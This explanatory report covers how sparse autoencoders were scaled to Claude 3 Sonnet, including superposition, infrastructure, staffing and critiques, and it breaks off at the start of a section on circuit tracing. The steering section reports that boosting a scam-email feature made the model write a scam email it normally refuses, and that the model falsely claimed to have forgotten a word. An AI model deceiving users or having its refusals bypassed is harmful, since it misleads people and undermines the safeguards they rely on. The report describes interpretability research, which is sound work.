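# Engineering-heavy interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the scaling of dictionary learning

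## Dictionary learning, and why scaling it became an engineering job

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Dictionary learning is one method researchers use to split the network's internals into parts a person can understand. It rewrites the numbers inside a language model as a sum of a few components, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. From 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put staff and computing power into the method and scaled it from toy networks to very large models. The core mathematics stayed simple, but the software for training, storage and display grew, and so did the amount of work for engineers.

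### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which you can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Researchers can take activations from the residual stream or from the neurons in a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

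Single neurons are poor units of meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in activation space that involve many neurons. A feature is a direction that represents one concept, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The idea that models compute with features is a hypothesis, though *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still lists it as a leading view.

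Features and neurons fail to line up partly because a language model has more things to represent than dimensions to represent them in. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus many abstract ideas, in at most a few thousand dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Networks can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is active only rarely.

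*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to check. One network had five artificial features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more than two and tolerated some overlap. This depended on a ReLU at the output, which turns negative numbers into zero and so filters out small amounts of interference. A purely linear version never stored more than one feature per dimension. The paper said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, still called the theory useful but not much tested.

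Chris Olah, who guided the research at Anthropic, wrote in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem.

### The sparse autoencoder

Undoing superposition means recovering the directions from the activations alone. Dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had applied to vision in the 1990s, does this by searching for a large set of directions (the dictionary) such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The version that took over in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a two-layer network that rebuilds activations from a few active features. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

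f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

and training adjusts it to minimise, on average over many activations, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is an activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder E is a table of weights with n columns and m rows, one row per feature, where m is usually much larger than n. The vectors a and b are offsets that training also sets. The ReLU outputs f, a list of m feature strengths, none of them negative and most of them zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction. Multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results gives x̂, the reconstruction. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths times λ, a number the researchers choose to set how much sparsity counts.

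An example small enough to do by hand has two-number activations (n = 2) and three features (m = 3), with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the rows of the encoder equal these directions, both offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1. For the activation x = (2, 0.1), the encoder gives 2 for the first feature, −0.91 for the second and −1.09 for the third. The ReLU zeroes the two negative values, so f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.21.

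The sum 2.058 × d₁ + 0.115 × d₂ reconstructs x exactly, but its penalty is 0.1 × 2.173, or about 0.217. The slightly wrong answer with one feature scores better than the exact answer with two, because the penalty is meant to favor using fewer features.

The same encoder can miss a feature when both are present. Suppose features 1 and 2 have strengths 2 and 1, so that x = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 1.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Features interfere far less in thousands of dimensions than in two, but this interference is why the method needs sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. The loss also favors understating feature strengths. In the first example, lowering f₁ from 2 to 1.95 makes the reconstruction worse but cuts the loss to 0.2075, because the penalty increases with the strength of active features as well as their number. Templeton and colleagues believed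 that this "shrinkage" significantly harmed their autoencoders.

If directions could have any length, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fixed each direction's length at one, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

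A bigger problem is the dead feature, one that never activates on a large sample of text. A feature stuck at zero gets no correction from training, so it wastes capacity. Bricken and colleagues used "resampling" to address this. At four points in the training run, they found features that had been silent for 12,500 steps and redirected them toward activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The problem still grew with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of one million, and about 65% in their dictionary of 34 million.

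### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Two papers applied this to language models within a few weeks of each other. The first, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came from outside the large labs. The five researchers had ties to the open research group EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the nonprofit Apollo Research. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models. The team worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations are 512 and 1,024 numbers long. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

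To measure whether features made sense, they had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then predicted the feature's activations on other text from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but the lead shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, with the first five features in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

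Cunningham and colleagues edited the activations of Pythia-410M on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply the right name, and could redirect the answer by changing fewer SAE features than principal components. But the autoencoder's reconstructions lost a lot of information. Substituting them for one layer's activations in Pythia-70M raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40. The method also partly failed on MLP blocks, where fewer than half the features might be active enough to interpret in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons.

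Anthropic's paper followed in October. Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model in much more depth. The model was a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, small enough that a modest dictionary might cover most of its features, and it had a nearly linear path from features to output. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many activations as the outside group used, and concentrated on one dictionary of 4,096 features.

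In that dictionary, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched this feature. A second model, which differed only in its random starting point, yielded a feature whose activations correlated with those of the first at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked such cases because they were easy to analyze, so they also scored a random sample. One of them rated the items on a 14-point scale without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, though this result rests on a single rater and 162 items.

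It is harder to say how much of the model the features captured. Replacing the real MLP activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of the block's contribution to predicting text, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", since each further increase probably requires many more features than the last.

The main finding of both papers is that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons and affect what the model does. Neel Nanda, then an outside commentator on Anthropic's paper, trained his own autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to hold up. The five outsiders had worked on the deeper models, but Anthropic had more data, more thorough checks and better tooling, including a public browser for every feature in 90 dictionaries.

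Before settling on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers had also tried older dictionary-learning algorithms and training models without superposition. They dropped the second approach after finding that neurons could still respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues credit an earlier outside report by Lee Sharkey and others with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one of several options.

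### What a larger model multiplies

Bricken and colleagues ended by predicting that much of the field's agenda would now depend on "succeeding at a difficult engineering and scaling problem", one that suited frontier labs. The growth in autoencoder size supports this. An SAE with m features, trained on activations with n entries, has about 2 × n × m weights, because the encoder and decoder each hold one weight for every pairing of a feature with an entry. Their main dictionary has about 4 million weights. For a single layer 10,000 neurons wide, with a hundred features per neuron, they calculated 20 billion. That layer is twenty times as wide as the one used for their main dictionary, and its autoencoder is nearly five thousand times as large.

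The compute needed for training rises with the number of features times the number of training steps, as Templeton and colleagues note, and both have to increase. Larger models seem to hold more concepts, and the additional ones are rare. Olah gave the example of an autoencoder with 13 million features that had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops. He guessed that at least a hundred times as many features were still missing. Finding a feature for one of those coffee shops takes a bigger dictionary and also more text, because the feature can only emerge if the training data mention the shop often enough.

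Engineers first have to run all that text through the model and store the activations. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, recently collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Compressed, they filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. A naive setup processing 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year. Goodfire's engineers modified software of the kind companies use to serve models to customers, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. At that speed, ten machines could finish the job in six hours. Much of the difficulty was in writing code to trace every activation back to its token, because serving software gets its speed by merging unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long ones into chunks.

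The autoencoder also becomes too large for one GPU. *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a discussion in which Anthropic's researchers recalled that their early SAEs ran on a single GPU. The larger ones had to run across many, so the team had to decide how to divide up the weights.

One person could rate a sample from a dictionary of 4,096 features, but nobody can read through millions, so the labs needed automatic descriptions, search tools and displays that stay usable at that size. Automation can also be expensive. Bricken and colleagues considered having a large language model predict the activations of 100,000 features from their descriptions, and estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000, at 2023 prices, for one text of 4,096 tokens.

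### Who did the work

None of the three labs publishes an organisation chart, so the evidence on staffing comes from papers, job advertisements and the teams' own posts. The most informative source is a paper's contribution statement, which lists who did what. According to the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken first implemented and advocated sparse autoencoders, and Adly Templeton, with Bricken and Tom Conerly, did the engineering that scaled up the experiments. Brian Chen built the feature browser. Tom Henighan led the project after taking it over from Tristan Hume, Shan Carter managed the team, and Olah gave general research guidance. Bricken and Templeton appear under both infrastructure and algorithms, so the team does not divide neatly into scientists and engineers.

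Such statements give no hours and seldom a job title, so a week's help and a year's work can each take up one line. Author lists are not headcounts either. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists 24 authors at the top and 25 in its citation entry. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 26 at the top and 22 in the citation entry, but the same page puts Anthropic's interpretability team at 18 people, so some authors presumably worked on other teams. The author list may also leave out contributors, since the paper thanks whole departments, including those that trained the model and ran the computing cluster, without giving the number of people involved or how much of their time the project used.

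Author order is no better a guide. The outside group's paper appeared at a conference the following year under the same title, with the same five authors in a different order (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the original version, is also listed as an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with Anthropic as his affiliation. Job advertisements show only whom a team hoped to hire. In May 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team was looking for managers, research scientists and research engineers, but didn't say how many of each.

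## Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, 2023–2024

After dictionary learning worked on a one-layer model, Anthropic's interpretability team set out to apply it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in April 2024, the team described superposition as "the main blocker" to understanding language models. It said the results on the small model had persuaded it that superposition had changed from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge".

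The jobs Anthropic advertised paid $280,000 to $520,000 a year. Most of the work was the kind any company with a large computing cluster needs, such as making big jobs more reliable, moving large volumes of data, spreading training over many GPUs, and planning for machine failures. Applicants had to know Python but not interpretability, though wanting to learn about it counted in their favour. The people hired would also design and run experiments. "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research," Anthropic wrote, and it expected all its technical staff to do both.

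One of the sample projects was Garcon, a tool that lets researchers access a large model's internals from a Jupyter notebook, an interactive document for running code a piece at a time. Researchers can read any activation in a small model with a few lines of code because the model fits on one machine. A model the size of Sonnet runs across many processors on a shared cluster, so without a tool like Garcon they might have to write new cluster software for each new question about it.

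Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, ten of them hired during 2023. Though small for a company, the team was large for mechanistic interpretability, a field that Anthropic guessed had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide. The team had 18 people by May, but not all of them worked on dictionary learning, since it also had groups for attention and for circuits.

### Who built what

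In the contribution statement of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues give the leaders the same roles as in the earlier paper: Henighan led the project, Olah gave research guidance and Carter managed the team. Most of the rest is about software. These are the main systems, in roughly the order in which an experiment uses them:

| System | Purpose | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Job orchestration | Runs chains of cluster jobs that depend on each other | Jonathan Marcus (core system), Tom Henighan (prototype), with Tom Conerly, Adly Templeton, Brian Chen and Trenton Bricken |
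| Activation collection | Records Sonnet's activations on large amounts of text | Templeton, Conerly |
| Shuffle | Puts the activations in random order | Marcus, with Conerly |
| Tensor parallelism | Splits one autoencoder across several accelerator cards | Templeton |
| Baseline runs | Retrains a standard set of autoencoders for comparison | Marcus, Conerly |
| Feature displays | Show the text that activates each feature | Templeton, Marcus, Conerly (scaling); Chen, Adam Pearce (front end) |
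| Recording and injecting activations | Lets researchers change activations while Sonnet runs | Andy Jones |
| Steering interface | Lets researchers set a feature's strength and read the result | Jack Lindsey, with Marcus and Conerly |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists two core contributors, Templeton and Conerly. Nearly all of their credits are for training and data systems, and the contribution statement doesn't credit either of them with finding a particular feature. First authors in this field usually design the experiments, so these credits suggest that the main difficulty was building those systems.

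Some of the staff did both engineering and research. Lindsey ran scaling experiments, built the steering interface, led the steering tests and searched for safety-related features. Bricken proposed one of the bigger improvements to the loss, added support for images and ran the automated comparison of features with neurons. Others specialised, with Nick Turner credited mainly for analysing the specificity of features and Adam Jermyn mostly for finding and mapping families of features. Conerly and Templeton were primarily responsible for responding when the team's software tests failed, and Templeton organised a clean-up of the code that involved nine other people.

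### Collecting and shuffling the activations

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so an autoencoder takes less compute to train there, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. They also worried about "cross-layer superposition", their term for a feature that a model builds up over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it. The residual stream collects the parts of such a feature that earlier layers have written, but not the parts that later layers add.

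An experiment ran as a chain of jobs that collected activations, shuffled them, trained the autoencoder, found example texts for every feature and drew the displays. Each job needed the output of the one before, and the orchestration software started it when its inputs were ready. The software could also run only part of the chain, so fixing a mistake in the displays didn't require collecting the activations again.

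Shuffling the activations became one of the harder engineering problems. A token's activation depends on the text before it, so Sonnet has to process each document in order, and activations from the same document come out next to each other. The team trained the dictionary in batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations, adjusting all the weights a little after each batch. Without shuffling, a batch might come from only a handful of documents. A batch full of recipes would shift the whole dictionary towards cookery, and the next batch would shift it towards something else. Shuffling makes each batch a small random sample of all the text.

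A program can reorder a small dataset by loading all of it into memory, but the data for Sonnet were much too big for that. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of Anthropic's post "The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability", puts the size at 100 terabytes. That figure is second-hand and best taken as rough, since the summary elsewhere refers to petabytes, as does *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*.

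According to the consultancy's summary, Anthropic's first method divided the output into chunks and read the entire dataset once for every chunk, which came to take days. It is easy to see why. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, 100 terabytes makes 1,000 chunks, and 1,000 readings of 100 terabytes is 100 petabytes of reading. The replacement was a shuffle in several passes, spread over many machines. The textbook version has two:

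1. Many machines each read a different slice of the data once. They send every activation to one of 1,000 piles, choosing the pile at random each time. A pile ends up with about 100 gigabytes, drawn from all over the dataset.
2. Each pile now fits in memory. A machine loads it, shuffles it in the ordinary way and writes it out. Laid end to end, the piles are a random ordering of the whole dataset.

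This method reads the data twice instead of 1,000 times, and it also works for larger datasets. If the machines can only fill 100 piles at a time, the first pass makes piles of one terabyte, and an extra pass divides each of those into 100 piles of 10 gigabytes. Each additional pass requires reading and writing the data once more, and multiplies the amount of data the system can handle by the number of piles the machines can fill at a time.

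Anthropic's engineers kept their old shuffle until it was holding back everything else, then redesigned it. In the recorded discussion behind *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, the team described a recurring choice between writing quick code for one experiment and writing careful code that would save effort later.

### An autoencoder larger than most language models

Anthropic keeps Sonnet's size secret, so nobody outside can work out exactly how much data the team had or how big its autoencoders were. Assuming a width for the residual stream gives a rough idea. The online critique *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* uses about 12,000, the width of OpenAI's older GPT-3, while one of its readers guessed about 8,200, by analogy with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Take 8,192, a round number in binary. Each activation is then a list of 8,192 numbers,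 and at two bytes per number it fills 16,384 bytes:

100 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 16,384 bytes ≈ 6.1 billion activations

That is slightly fewer than the 8 billion activations Bricken and colleagues used for a one-layer model, but each activation vector has 16 times as many entries.

The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 features, so its encoder and decoder together come to

2 × 8,192 × 33,554,432 ≈ 550 billion weights

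This is about three times the size of GPT-3. If the comparison with Llama is right, the dictionary for a single layer had nearly eight times as many weights as the model it was meant to explain. The conclusion does not depend much on the guessed width, since a width of 12,288 would give 4 billion activations and 825 billion weights.

At two bytes each, 550 billion weights take up 1.1 terabytes, which requires 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs more memory because Adam, the optimiser the team used, keeps two running averages for every weight. Even if those are also stored at two bytes each, the total is more than 3 terabytes, which requires more than 40 GPUs, before counting any data.

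Templeton therefore used tensor parallelism, which divides a single layer's weights between cards. Autoencoders are well suited to this. The natural way is to give each card a block of features, with their encoder and decoder weights. Every card receives the same activation, computes the strengths of its own features and multiplies each strength by that feature's direction. The sum of the cards' results is the full reconstruction. The cards only have to exchange lists of 8,192 numbers, rather than the strengths of 34 million features.

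### Choosing settings without an agreed measure of quality

A run this large was too expensive to repeat until it came out right, so the team chose most of its settings using smaller runs. Conerly argued for retraining a standard set of autoencoders at regular intervals. Experimenters could compare new ideas with these baselines, which also exposed code changes that had made results worse without anyone noticing. Anthropic's April 2024 update said the team adopted a change if it lowered the loss by at least 1% across different models and settings, or if it left the loss about the same and made the setup simpler. The team considered the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity* to be including direction lengths in the sparsity penalty.

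The team chose the size and length of its training runs with a method adapted from language model planning. Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan trained many autoencoders with different numbers of features and training steps, and recorded the lowest loss they reached with each amount of computing. Over the range they tested, this loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The team extended these trends to decide how long to train the 34-million-feature dictionary, and used a similar trend to determine roughly where to search for the best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Anthropic said in its announcement of the results that its experience of training Claude had carried over directly to this part of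 the work.

A lower loss is a less reliable sign of success for a sparse autoencoder than for a language model, whose loss measures how well it predicts text, which is close to what its makers want. Templeton and colleagues wanted features that people can understand, but their autoencoders' loss measured a mix of accuracy and sparsity. They found that a lower loss usually came with more interpretable features, but had "little confidence" that their loss was the best one to use. One exception came when they tried a differently shaped sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, to stop the autoencoder understating feature strengths. The mix of accuracy and sparsity improved, but the features became harder to interpret, and nobody knew why.

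### What the three dictionaries contained

The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The April tests on a small four-layer model had produced more accurate reconstructions with fewer features. With the same penalty setting and a dictionary of 131,072 features, the error was about 16% with 33 features active.

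Dead features were the clearest failure of the small-scale tuning. In April, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and that it could train dictionaries of several million features "without issues". On Sonnet, 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only 11 times as many live ones.

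The live features were often impressive. The team found a Golden Gate Bridge feature using mostly English display text, but it was also the strongest feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in other languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another feature responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, and division by zero, but not to typing errors in English prose. The team described it as a feature for errors in code based on tests of individual cases like these, which are stronger evidence than a list of the texts that activate it most.

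Researchers could find examples like these only because the displays worked at this scale. For every feature, the system had to search a large body of text for the passages that activated it most. The consultancy's summary mentions 100 million data points. If those are tokens, there are more than 3 quadrillion token-feature pairings, too many to store. But with fewer than 300 features active on each token, fewer than 30 billion pairings have non-zero values. Machines can process separate portions of the text, keep the non-zero values, sort them by feature and merge the results. The summary describes roughly this process.

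To measure whether features matched their descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four chosen features. A score of 0 meant that the text was unrelated to the description, and 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text. Strong activations scored well for all four features, but weak activations, which are far more common, did not. Based on Anthropic's own chart, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually activates on text irrelevant to the bridge, and that its name fits less than 10% of its activations. In practice, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the code-error feature was active would raise mostly false alarms, and setting a higher threshold would make it miss real errors.

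Templeton and colleagues expected this objection and replied that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. A reader of the critique agreed that strength should count and suggested weighting each activation by its size instead of counting them all equally. Weighting would justify the feature's name, but the weak activations are still part of the reconstruction, and nobody had explained what they were for.

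The comparison with neurons was broader, because it used random samples. Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better on average for the features. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation with any neuron in an earlier layer was 0.3 or less, so most features did not simply duplicate a neuron. The critic thought 0.3 was surprisingly high, since a simulation with random numbers had not reached 0.02. Both readings can be right, because the correlations are far above chance but too weak for features and neurons to be interchangeable.

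### Steering

Text that activates a feature shows what the feature responds to. It does not show that Sonnet uses the feature for anything. To test that, the team changed features while the model was running. Write the activation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and e is everything it missed. The researchers set one feature's strength fᵢ to a chosen value c, rebuilt the reconstruction and added e back unchanged. Since nothing else in the sum moves, the result is

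x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Later layers then continue from x′. The team did this at every token, and leaving e alone meant that the missing third of the variance did no damage.

When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Sonnet answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic let the public try a version of this model, which existed for only 24 hours according to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*. Turning up the code-error feature made Sonnet report an error in correct code. Turning it far down made Sonnet predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault. With one small change to the prompt, Sonnet also rewrote the program correctly, though Templeton and colleagues warned that the rewriting was sensitive to details of the prompt.

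Several tests involved behaviour that matters for safety. When the researchers activated a feature for scam emails, Sonnet wrote one, which it normally refuses to do. In another test, a user told Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, although a model of this kind can't forget on request. The researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before this false answer. When they set the feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

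These tests are good evidence that the chosen directions influence Sonnet's output in ways that fit their descriptions. They are weaker evidence about how Sonnet normally works, because the team usually had to set features beyond any value seen in training to get an interesting result. The team suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and it was changing only one. Sonnet also has features for treachery and biological weapons, but the team cautioned that these features alone don't show how it is inclined to behave, since its training text contained a lot about both and a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

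### The cost of a complete dictionary

The team also checked which concepts the dictionaries had missed. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and many of the streets in them, but Hoagy Cunningham found that the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The method was to give Sonnet a borough's name, have a model describe the five most active features, and ask a person whether any description singled out that borough.

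Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary can lack a feature for a concept and still capture the information, since one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. But someone who wants to monitor a particular concept needs to know which features to check, and the dictionaries did not guarantee that. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary and found matches for only 7 in its list from the largest. The lists were probably incomplete, as a reply objected, so the count is better evidence of what Anthropic published than of what the dictionary contained. Other concepts did carry over and were divided more finely. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the next had two and the largest had eleven.

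The more often a concept appeared in the text, the more likely it was to have its own feature. The team tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group. In every dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is about one token in 12 million. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

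A dictionary with a billion live features would have 83 times as many as the largest one trained. If a concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text for the autoencoder to learn it, as Anthropic's researchers suppose, the text would also have to grow 83-fold. The compute needed rises with the product of dictionary size and amount of text, so it would grow by a factor of 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, even if the share of dead features stayed at 65%. This estimate covers only one layer. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, supposed for the sake of argument that Sonnet has 100 layers, and pointed out that both the training and the analysis would have to be repeated for each.

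Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which they called untenable. They hoped for more efficient algorithms. One idea was to activate only part of a huge autoencoder at a time. Another was to learn rare features from less text by using gradients, which measure how each activation affects the model's predictions. Anthropic had briefly tried gradients on a one-layer model, and at first glance the resulting features were about as good as the usual ones.

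The view in the job advertisement was half right. Engineering had been enough to extract millions of interpretable features from a commercial model, which many people had doubted would work, but it was not going to extract all of them. "Scaling Monosemanticity" listed other obstacles that it described as fundamental and in need of new research, including superposition in the attention layers and features spread over several layers.

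### Demonstrations without a competitor

The most pointed criticism came from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the paper appeared, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders would achieve, with a probability for each. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on the prediction site Manifold, reproduces them. He gave the highest probability, 99%, to the prediction that people would look at the text that activates features and judge whether it made sense. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that the paper had achieved the first three and none of the other seven. The sixth, which he judged unmet, was finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could.

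He wrote that the paper had "underperformed my expectations" and gave it a score of −0.74. Under his rule, an achievement with probability p earned 1 − p points and a failure lost p points. The total is the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 achievements and got 3, a mild disappointment. His stronger complaint was that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples and proofs of concept, describing them in general terms, and justifying them by their value for safety without showing that the method beat any alternative. He had begun to wonder whether the work was better explained as "safety washing".

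A reader asked why the steering results did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that they were a proof of concept, but that the researchers had picked features after seeing which ones the dictionary contained. He said a fair test would set a list of changes to the model's behaviour in advance, try to make them, and compare autoencoders with fine-tuning and other established methods. He admitted that the comparison would be hard to do well, because an autoencoder takes a lot of computing before the first edit and little afterwards.

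He also said that the paper had no baseline for its edits, but Lindsey had built one for a few cases. He made linear probes, which are simple detectors for one chosen property, from the same handful of examples used to find a feature. He subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones and used the difference as a direction. The team could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the feature had worked. But probes are usually trained on many more examples, so these conditions were close to the worst for them. Templeton and colleagues said that it "remains to be seen" whether the features' advantage would matter in practice. Google DeepMind's researchers later ran a more demanding comparison with probes.

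Other replies questioned whether the demand was fair. One of Casper's readers argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models at all, and that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. Burget had seen few innovations in the paper beyond scale, and wrote that "none of the old challenges have gone away". Joseph Bloom, who also worked on sparse autoencoders, agreed with Burget that scale was the point of the paper, so he thought it unproductive to criticize the paper for not proving that interpretability is useful.

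That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a less convincing one of how Anthropic presented it, since the company's case for the research rested on safety. Anthropic conceded the main point in its announcement, saying it still needed to show that the safety-related features could improve safety. Casper had blamed publicity like Anthropic's for a policy document from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems being black boxes. When readers replied that the paper was full of caveats and that the firm was responsible for its own false statement, he called their points "basically fair".

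Manifold users also bet on whether at least eight of the ten achievements on Casper's list would be public within a year, by any group, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. Three were already credited, so this required five of the remaining seven. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025.

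## Anthropic's circuit tracing, 2024–2025

A dictionary like the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet shows which features are active at one layer, but not how the model gets from them to its answer. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a Texas feature is active. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin", in which case the Texas feature may have had no effect on the answer. The same features could be active either way. Steering the Texas feature would show whether it can change the answer, but not which earlier features activated it or which later ones it acted through.

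A circuit is a set of connected features that produces some behaviour. In March 2025 Anthropic's team published two papers on tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

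### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a poor starting point for circuits. An MLP block with nonlinear neurons sits between an SAE feature in one layer and an SAE feature in the next. How much the first feature raises the second therefore depends on what else is active, so no single number describes the connection.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP block itself. It has the same two-layer form as an SAE, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input. The nonlinear step now happens inside the transcoder's features, and the features are connected mostly by multiplication by fixed weights and addition. In a 2024 conference paper, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to find circuits.

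Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature belongs to one layer and takes its input from the residual stream there, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k and yₖ is the output of that layer's MLP block, the transcoder computes

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

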